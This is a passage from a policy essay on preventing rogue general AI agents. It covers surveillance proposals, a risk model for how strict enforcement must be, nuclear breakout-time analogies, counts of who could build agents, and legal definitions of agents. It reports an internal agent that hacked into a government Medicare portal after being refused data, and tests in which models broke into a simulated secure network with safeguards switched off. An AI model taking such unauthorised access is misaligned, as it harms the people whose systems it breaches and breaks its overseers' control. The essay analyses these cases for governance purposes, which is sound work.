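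He also mentions a cruder measure for a world without universal monitoring, locking up anybody who seems to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks the public might accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter after a few cities had been destroyed. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 plotters, and catching them all at a hundred to one would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

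Nielsen doubts that any benefit would justify the Panopticon and suspects that there are other solutions. One idea is "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it protects people's liberties while it detects and suppresses catastrophic risks. Nielsen argues that safe AI designs help only if good actors build the AI, whereas surveillance covers bad actors too. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, so it should be possible to improve on them. But Nielsen has not designed such a system and says that doing so would take extensive work.

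The obvious danger is tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges that even a system on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that improved social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, which resembles the revocable permissions that Drexler later proposed. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a crisis. Neither answer helps much if one group captures all the parties required to consent. An AI that watches everybody and can send the police would also be a prime target for a rogue agent. Dividing the work among separate services, as Drexler recommends, would make the system harder to take over.

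Ćirković argues that repression also creates the people it is supposed to stop. This "Ye Wenjie effect" is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the mechanism is believable. Bostrom's arithmetic limits how much the effect matters for Type-1 vulnerabilities, since doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise the risk only about as much as halving it would lower it.

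Bostrom presents his argument as a reason for stronger policing and governance that must be weighed against other considerations, and he gives no overall verdict. He says he leaves out most of the downsides because people already know them. Hanson objects that an author who looks for new benefits of governance should also look for new harms, and warns that "bad cases make bad law". In the Clearer Thinking interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Bostrom said he chose the name "freedom tag" to emphasise how Orwellian the device was. He said his instincts favoured individuals over the state apparatus, but he was agnostic about whether more surveillance would make the future better.

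### Governing states

The services plan takes for granted most of the global governance it needs. Good policing in one country does nothing about a neighbour that refuses to police. For a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom writes that it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to lack the necessary controls, even if it refused them to protect its citizens' privacy. The same would be true of a general agent that no defence could contain. Domestic policing also doesn't restrain a government that wants such an agent for itself. It may even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its people.

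AI services could help states check on one another. Drexler suggests that states use structured transparency to give verifiable assurances about their military capabilities while revealing only what is necessary, though they would still have to agree to do so.

With effective global governance, Bostrom says, the solution to a Type-2a vulnerability "becomes trivial", because the governing body can forbid every state to use the technology destructively. This assumes that a body able to solve a problem will choose to solve it, yet many governments subsidise fossil fuels within their own borders when they could stop without anyone else's permission. A world government would also be a single point of failure, as he acknowledges, and if a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no rival left to show a better way. He notes that a dominant superpower could in theory stabilise the world by imposing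 its will on everyone else. Other states would have good reason to resist its rise, however, and might build general agents to do so.

Waiting for a clear threat is risky too. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom thinks there could be only hours or days of warning before a new vulnerability. A state can build surveillance systems in advance and leave them mostly unused, but it is much harder to have an international agreement ready before the parties accept that they need one.

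His recent suggestions are more modest. In the interview for Gulan Media, he proposed that Chinese investors buy shares in American AI companies and vice versa, so that each side gains from the other's success. This would rely on existing property law and could make a race somewhat less attractive, but it would not give either government the right to inspect the other's laboratories.

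## Estimating how strict enforcement must be

In a simple model, how strict enforcement must be depends on how many actors can build general agents and how strong the defence is. The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for general agents.

Suppose *N* actors can build a rogue agent. Each year, each of them has a chance *p* of completing one, on purpose or by accident, without anyone stopping them. Each completed agent has a chance *q* of beating the services-based defence and causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. Over *T* years, the expected number of such failures is *NTpq*. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*NTpq*).

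If *p* = 1%, *q* = 10% and *T* = 10 years, the expected number of failures with ten actors is 0.1, and the risk of at least one is about 9.5%. With a thousand actors, the expected number is 10 and at least one failure is nearly certain. Keeping the risk to 1% over the decade requires *pq* to be at most about 1 in 10,000 for ten actors and 1 in 1,000,000 for a thousand.

Only the product of *p* and *q* matters here. This complicates the services plan, because the services that Drexler describes could lower *q* while raising *p*. If a new generation of them made *q* ten times smaller and *p* ten times larger, the risk would be unchanged.

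*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses nearly the same model to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people have the means to end it. The median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by the expected number of failures per year. With the figures above, that is about 70 years for ten actors and eight months for a thousand.

Sotos counts only actors who have everything they need, including a way to deliver the weapon. Designs for nuclear weapons are fairly well known, but he estimates that only about two people could end civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a hypothetical weapon based on genetic techniques, he roughly approximates the number of capable actors by the 180,000 or so people who had published at least five papers in that field over eight years. Whether general agents are more like nuclear weapons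 or genetic techniques in this respect depends mainly on what hardware they need and which models anyone can download.

The number of actors can also grow. If there are ten actors in the first year and the number doubles every year, they will have about as many chances to build a rogue agent over a decade as a thousand actors would if their number stayed constant. A government that set its rules for only ten actors would make the rules about a hundred times too lax.

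### Shared flaws and repeated attempts

The formula treats each rogue agent as an independent test of the defence, but defensive services built on the same few models may share a flaw. Suppose instead that *q* = 10% is the chance that the defence has a flaw every rogue agent can exploit, and that without such a flaw it stops them all. The risk with a thousand actors then falls from near certainty to 10%, and with ten actors it falls from 9.5% to 6.3%.

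This hardly relaxes the standard. To bring the risk down to 1%, governments would still have to cut *p* to about 1 in 1,000 for ten actors or 1 in 100,000 for a thousand, the same as if failures were independent. If the flaw exists, a thousand actors at the original *p* would send about 100 agents through it in ten years.

The risk is higher if *p* and *q* rise together, as they might when somebody releases a model that makes agents both easier to build and harder to contain. If *p* is 0.2% and *q* is 2% in half the years, and 1.8% and 18% in the other half, the averages are still 1% and 10%, but the ten-year risk with ten actors rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

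Determined builders account for a disproportionate share of the risk. One actor who completes a rogue agent every year adds as much to the expected number of failures as a hundred actors who each have a 1% chance of completing one that year. If the defence fails one time in ten, that actor has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once within a decade. Catching the few most persistent builders could therefore do more good than deterring many half-hearted ones.

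Both sides also learn from repeated attempts. If defenders learned enough from each contained agent to halve *q* the next time, starting from 10%, the total risk would stay below 19% no matter how many agents appeared. If the builders learned faster and *q* doubled each time, the chance of a failure from four agents would be 91%, compared with 34% if nobody learned. Defenders can learn only from attempts they hear about, so incident reports have some value even when they arrive too late to stop the incident.

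### Three levels of enforcement

How much enforcement the world needs depends most on what the defence can do without help. The table gives the largest yearly *p* per actor that keeps the ten-year risk at 1%, for three illustrative values of *q*.

| What the defence can do | *q* | Limit on *p*, ten actors | Limit on *p*, a thousand actors | Enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb nearly every rogue agent | 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 in 100 | Registration and reporting |
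| Contain most agents if warned | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Detection that beats breakout time |
| Contain none | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Near-total prevention |

If the defence almost never fails, governments mainly need to know which general agents exist and what goes wrong with them. Builders would register their agents and report failures, and defenders would repair the weaknesses. It is hard to establish that *q* is that small. To be 95% confident that a defence fails less than once in 10,000 times, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Drexler's simulated contests could supply that many, but only against attacks that the simulation can represent. If this level of enforcement were too lax, the early sign would be defenders taking longer and spending more to contain each agent.

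Suppose instead that the defence fails 1% of the time when it has warning and every time when it has none. If inspectors catch 90% of attempts in time, the overall failure rate is 10.9%, nearly all of it from the attempts they miss. If they catch 99%, it falls to about 2%. So when the defence depends on warning, better detection lowers the failure rate far more than better weapons do.

If no defence works, enforcers have to stop the agents from existing. Bringing *p* down from 1% to 1 in 1,000,000 means stopping 99.99% of the agents that a thousand actors would otherwise complete. Bostrom thinks his imagined pathogen would probably destroy civilisation within a few years if nobody imposed such controls. Enforcers would also find it very hard to tell whether prevention was good enough. Ten years without a rogue agent from a thousand actors would show, with 95% confidence, only that *p* was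 below about 1 in 3,300, which is 300 times the permitted level.

Today's agents probably require no more than registration and reporting, because they are not capable enough to devastate civilisation whatever the defence does. But the required level of enforcement rises with the capability of the strongest agent anyone can build, and it can rise without any government noticing.

### Breakout time in nuclear safeguards

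If enforcement relies on warning, detection and response together must take less than the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to go from the first detectable breach to a working prohibited system.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material someone might be able to make a bomb from. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency then estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into finished metal parts, pessimistically assuming that the state has already made and tested the rest of the bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

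These estimates guide how often inspectors should visit. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary set "timeliness" goals of one month for detecting the diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) argues that the one-month goal is too long because a state could finish its bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Cochran supports this estimate by calculating that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Cochran also argues that a month is too short for diplomats to organise any useful pressure, and doubts that the agency's staff could even report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before the parts were ready. Actual inspections are also less frequent than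 the goals require, because the agency lacks resources and member states resist.

When detection can't get much faster, negotiators can try to make breakout slower, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Before the deal, Iran needed two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The deal limited Iran's enrichment capacity and uranium stockpile so that this would take at least a year. The agreement does not explicitly mandate the one-year timeline, which results from these limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024). Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, said the year was meant to leave enough time for an international response.

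The target had a serious gap because the estimate behind it assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, while the US government long thought it more likely to use secret ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran exceeded the deal's limits, and by May 2025 US defence intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week". State Department officials said that even a full return to the limits would not have restored the one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. AI developers cannot unlearn a better training method either, so a limit that governments adopt late may gain less time than the same limit adopted early.

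The ability to detect violations can disappear much faster than it can be built. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) adds that inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran itself declared. National intelligence agencies still watch the country, but no outsider can count its uranium.

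### Breakout time for AI

The breakout time for a rogue agent may be long or almost zero, depending on what its builder already has. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites figures from Epoch AI on how fast companies build frontier data centres. The fastest so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build will take twelve. Inspectors would therefore have months to notice someone who has to build a data centre first. Someone who already has the chips can skip the construction, and someone who has downloaded a capable enough model may need only an afternoon to add scaffolding.

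An AI violator's breakout time could fall even while everyone complies, whereas Iran's fell after it broke its limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI while the chips they own keep multiplying. At the start, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen frontier. Two years later, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have far more computing power, even though neither side's AI had advanced. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs at month 18.9, when the time left for a response drops below 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8.

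Those dates depend on assumed values, such as computing power doubling every six months, but the mechanism seems sound. It implies that an agreement to freeze AI capability must also limit the growth of computing power or keep speeding up detection. Gan's answer to cheating is less useful against rogue agents. In the model, a country that catches another cheating resumes its own development to protect its position. That would not contain the cheating country's agent and might produce another one.

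### How late warnings arrive now

A breach in Australia shows how long detection can currently take. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email,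 about 92 days after the breach itself.

Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the breach's impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

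If a defence absorbs most failures, a delay like this is embarrassing but tolerable, since Services Australia could still investigate and repair the weakness. If the defence depends on warning, a 92-day delay would leave about a month to respond to a violator who needed four months to build a data centre, and no time to respond to one who started with a downloaded model. This was also a fairly easy case, because the company that ran the agent had records to search and eventually reported itself, while someone hiding a rogue agent would not keep such records or come forward.

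California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes 24 hours, after which a government agency would coordinate any containment. The Medicare breach might not have counted as critical under either state's law, and neither law would have required a report to the Australian government. But if similar deadlines had applied in Australia from the day OpenAI recorded the breach, the government would have heard by 27 August (15 days), 15 August (72 hours) or 13 August (24 hours) instead of 10 September.

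Even the strictest of these deadlines would have saved only 28 days. The larger delay was the 54 days before discovery, which no reporting deadline can shorten because a company cannot report what it has not yet found. Regulators could measure this delay directly by having an authorised team run a harmless, unregistered agent and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.

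## Counting who could build a general agent

The number of actors who can build a rogue agent, *N* in the risk model, depends on how they would get a capable enough model. They could train one from scratch, adapt an open-weight model, train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, or steal a private model's weights. A group with a few thousand dollars can't afford to train a leading model, but it can download one that is only months behind the leaders.

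The count starts with a chosen level of capability. It includes every actor with the money, computers, skill and access to reach that level by at least one route, and actors with several routes open to them are counted only once. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to form the core of an agent that could devastate civilisation, so it makes sense to repeat the count for several levels.

### Training from scratch

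Training gets cheaper because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines both effects. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and the training method turns those operations into a performance of *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions rise over time, so the same performance costs less each year.

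*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. Pilz and colleagues report that machine-learning chips double their performance per dollar about every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year. Together, these trends make training roughly 3 to 8 times cheaper each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, near the bottom of the range.

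Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost falls threefold a year. It will cost about $37 million after three years and $1.4 million after six. If the cost fell eightfold a year instead, it would be about $2 million after three years.

These figures cover computation and leave out staff and failed experiments. Outsiders may also see slower falls, because leading companies now publish few of their methods. Pilz and colleagues say such advances spread mainly when employees change jobs.

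Estimating the number of capable actors from the cost requires an assumption about how budgets are distributed. If ten times as many organisations can spend $100 million as can spend $1 billion, and so on down the scale, then a threefold fall in cost each year would triple the number of capable actors each year. Ten actors would become 270 after three years and 7,290 after six, unless they ran short of chips or skilled people.

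The number is small today. The AI Index from Stanford HAI (2026) put six developers in the top tier in March 2026: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some public institutions can also train large models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training code.

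Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed given levels of training compute. They assume that the compute devoted to AI grows about fourfold a year, assign 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divide that among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the running total, with 90% intervals in brackets.

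| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Over 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

They also forecast that only 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The group near the frontier would therefore stay about the same size, while the number of models above any fixed level of training compute would keep growing.

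Kumar and Manning tested their method by using it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and the true numbers all fell within their intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. The forecasts also count models, and one company may release several, so there may be fewer developers than models. But their database omits many lesser-known models, and the count excludes any that developers keep private.

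Capable models can also fall below all of these levels. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scored about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index as xAI's Grok 4, which came out about six months earlier. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 86 times as much. Counting only the developers with the largest training runs would therefore have left out Moonshot.

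### Why the price of use is a different number

A much faster decline has had more publicity. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and report that it has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

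That is the price of using GPT-5.6 Luna after someone else has trained it, so it is very weak evidence of what the training cost.

The compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it can move in opposite directions. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the standard approximations that training a model with *P* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*PD* operations and running it takes about 2*P* operations per token. If a developer gets the same score from a model with half the parameters by training it on four times as much text, running the model takes half as many operations per token, but training it takes twice as many. Developers do make this trade. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

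Prices also include profit. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. The rate of decline varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of about 3-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 24-fold on another.

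Replacing 3 with 13 in the training example would give absurd results. The $1 billion model would cost $455,000 to train after three years and about $200 after six. A government that believed this would conclude that it could not limit who could train a model, and might give up on controls that would still be useful for years.

Once somebody has a model, the price of using it affects how many agents they can afford to run and for how long. An agent that costs $1,300 a day to run would cost $100 a day a year later if its price fell at the average rate.

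### Adapting an open-weight model

Someone who starts from an open-weight model pays nothing for its training, so the main questions are how good the best one is and what it takes to run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best models could be longer.

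Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla puts it at 4.4 months when measured by the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though their progress may well slow as their developers run out of leaders' methods to imitate.

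The lag is longer in hacking, which matters more for a rogue agent than most exam subjects do. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its six-to-seven-month estimate on tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

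Running the largest open models takes more than a laptop, since a model with a trillion parameters fills about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter. But people can rent the hardware, and many do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. People can also run open models at home. Epoch AI finds that the best ones able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

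*N* therefore grows in jumps here. Perhaps a handful of companies have a model of a given quality before its release, and a day later anyone who can rent a server has it too. Most of these people would still need some skill to turn the model into a working agent. *N* counts everyone who could make a dangerous one, though very few would want to.

### Copying answers and stealing weights

Training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists it among the ways developers might get around limits on training compute. The copier has to buy the answers and then pay for a fairly small amount of training. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million tokens for text from Fable 5.2, ten billion tokens would cost $400,000. The 13-fold decline does apply here, since the copier is a user of the stronger model. If prices fell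 at the average rate, answers of the same quality would cost about $31,000 after one year.

The copier also needs a decent model to start from, usually an open-weight one, so distillation adds fewer new actors than it seems to. It mostly helps people who already have a model improve it. Developers can make copying harder by limiting how much one customer can buy, or prevent it by keeping their best model private.

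A private model can still be stolen, and a thief gets the leader's model with no lag. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The cost of stealing a model depends on how well the developer guards the weights, not on how much the developer spent on training. The thief would still need enough computers to run the model.

The number of companies and agencies holding a dangerous model matters as much as the number of thieves. If each holder has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% with five holders and 33% with twenty. If a thief then publishes the weights, the theft has the same effect as an open release.

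Better models could also enable more people to commit theft. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which a model must break into a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. A simulated network is easier to attack than a company with an alert security team, but only a few experts used to have such skills.

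### Adding up the routes

Suppose a leading company reaches a dangerous level of capability today, and open-weight developers follow at their present pace. At first, only the leaders and anyone who can steal from them have such a model. After two to seven months, anyone who can rent a server has one, and after about a year, so does anyone with a good home computer. Over that year, the cost of training such a model from scratch would fall only from $1 billion to $333 million.

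So under present practice, *N* depends far more on the release of open weights than on the falling cost of training. If every developer withheld weights above the dangerous level, *N* would fall back to the number of actors who could train, distil or steal a model, and governments would have years to prepare for it to grow. But according to Mozilla, the United States debated and decided against a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open-weight models.

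To count actors who train in secret, governments could borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two agencies independently list the capable actors they know of. If one lists 40, the other lists 50, and 20 names appear on both, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The lists cover 70 different actors, so about 30 are on neither. The method assumes that being on one list makes an actor no more likely to be on the other. But both agencies will list the well-known companies and miss the careful hiders, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. As a cruder check, governments could track how often a strong new model comes from a developer that nobody had listed.

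### When the leaders' head start helps

Falling costs help the leading developers as well as everyone else. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given performance, from a "performance effect", which lets each investor get more performance for the same money. By the time a small company can afford a model as good as today's best, the leaders will have better ones. They therefore tend to encounter dangerous capabilities first and can prepare defences before others catch up. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) similarly argues that open models threaten the leaders' business less than they appear to, because frontier models are getting cheaper to run as well as smarter.

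The leaders also raise their spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a group with a fixed budget gets the equivalent of three times as much training each year, while a company that also quadruples its training budget gets twelve times as much. No company can quadruple its budget every year for long, but for now this growth widens the gap between the leaders and groups with fixed budgets.

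AISI's hacking tests fit this account. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into the Zero Energy network. Its successors, which are closed models, later broke in. Defenders could use the leading models to find and repair weaknesses in real networks during the several months before open models catch up.

That works when the outcome depends on who has the better AI and when the defenders have time to act. If a company took as long to notice a dangerous capability as OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach, up to 54 days, a lead of 64 days would leave ten days to prepare. Repairs also have to reach the people who need them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a model months behind the frontier, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

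A lead doesn't help when a fixed level of capability is enough to cause devastation, whatever the defenders have. Suppose that level is 80 on some scale, the leader is at 100 and a small group is at 60. A year later, at 130 and 90, the leader is still 40 points ahead, but the small group can now cause the disaster. Pilz and colleagues give the example of models that predict how proteins behave, where even a very capable model might not yield a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In such cases, governments would have to keep *N* small or stop nearly every attempt.

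The lead also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders could still run many more copies of their models than anyone else. The extra copies would help search for rogue agents or repair software, but not defend against a weapon that works the first time.

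A lead also offers no protection if the most advanced company loses control of its newest model, because defenders would have only older models to use against it. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to oversee the largest developers, where the most severe risks are likely to appear first. They also want governments to prepare restrictions early for any capability that strongly favours attackers. Developers would have to test for such capabilities before release, because otherwise people may discover some of them only after the model is widely available.

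## Writing a legal line between permitted services and prohibited agents

A law against general agents has to say which systems it covers, but as Drexler concedes, there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". He adds that groups of services may develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. When a listener at the 2018 talk asked when services with ever higher goals turn into agents, Drexler replied that researchers who discuss this agree there is "no sharp definition". He was inclined to call something an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, and if it plans and interacts with the world. This definition would be hard to apply as law, because two honest inspectors could disagree about how a system is "best thought of".

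Lawmakers can choose a legal line between services and agents even if the boundary is blurry. Speed limits, for example, work because drivers can read them and police can measure speed, although no natural boundary separates safe speeds from dangerous ones. Lawmakers should expect developers to build systems that barely comply.

A legal definition of a prohibited agent has to refer to things an inspector can check, such as code, logs and permissions. It has to cover an agent whose builder calls it a service or splits it into several services. It should leave ordinary services alone, partly because the services-based defence depends on them, and it should still work when developers change how they build AI. These demands conflict. A rule about today's software is easy to check but will soon be out of date, whereas a rule about "open-ended goals" will last but is very hard to check.

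### What present law covers

The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says this was deliberate, because legislators wanted a definition that would not need updating whenever AI designs changed. The act instead defines an "AI system", roughly as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. This definition covers both agents and translation software.

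Most of the act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Many agents therefore fall outside the category. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier for the most capable models.

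Under these rules, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but an agent whose owner tells it to make as much money as it can might not be, as long as the owner intends none of the listed uses. This makes sense for a law about safety and fundamental rights in particular uses, but it does not single out a system that is dangerous because it can do almost anything. Nannini and colleagues describe something close to a rogue agent, a system that changes its own goals or field of use without outside control, but they place it in "the domain of science fiction".

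Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven laws and policy frameworks from four continents and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. They warn that reserving the term for the most autonomous systems, at levels 4 and 5, creates a "de facto safe harbour" at level 3. They define a level 3 system as a single model that plans and carries out many steps but does not persist between tasks. Such a system can already do harm through its tools.

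The warning matters more for future laws than for present ones. One of its main examples is the European Data Protection Supervisor's use of "agentic AI" only for systems that coordinate several agents. That technical description is not binding, and the AI Act does not use the term, so nobody currently escapes a duty by staying at level 3. But if legislators copied the description into a ban, a builder could avoid the ban by using one agent instead of several.

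### Software, supervision, permissions and running time

A line based on architecture is the easiest to check. Osmond and Jego argue that a system becomes agentic when its model runs in a loop of reasoning, acting through tools and observing the result. On this view, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller one with such a loop and write access to a database has a great deal. The operator would only have to hand over the code, and an inspector could settle the question by reading it.

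But architecture is a poor way to choose which systems to prohibit, because it catches far too many. Nannini and colleagues report that the vast majority of agents share the same basic architecture, including those that process refunds and invoices. A ban based on architecture would also miss a person who spends all day typing a model's suggested commands into a computer. Architecture is still a reasonable way to choose which systems to examine.

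Lawmakers could base the line on supervision instead. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does. They imagine giving an agent the same request at each level, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy, without changing its model or tools. At level 1 the user plans the work and the agent suggests searches or code. At level 2 the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over at any point. At level 3 the agent plans and does the work but consults the user, who can comment or pause it. At level 4 the user only approves, and at level 5 the user only observes.

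A ban on level 5 would cover an agent that nobody supervises but allow a coding agent that waits for approval. However, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so an operator can raise the level after an inspection. A high level is also not always dangerous. They give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator.

Feng and colleagues' definition of a user includes other AI systems as well as people. If a law copied that definition, an agent could meet the approval requirement by asking a second agent, so the law would have to specify a human approver. Even then, a person who receives 960 requests in an eight-hour day has only 30 seconds to review each. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue developers "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. To get one, a developer would have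 to demonstrate the agent's level of autonomy. A regulator could also require operators to show from their records that the approver sometimes refuses requests.

A third approach is to regulate what a system can reach, such as bank accounts, rented servers, private data or the power to run any code it writes. Drexler points out that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, however intelligent it is and whatever hardware it uses. A rule about bank accounts and servers should therefore survive technical change better than one about loops. The operator would have to list the system's permissions, and an inspector could compare the list with the logs. Nannini and colleagues already recommend something similar under EU law. They say a provider's basic task is to make a full inventory of external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

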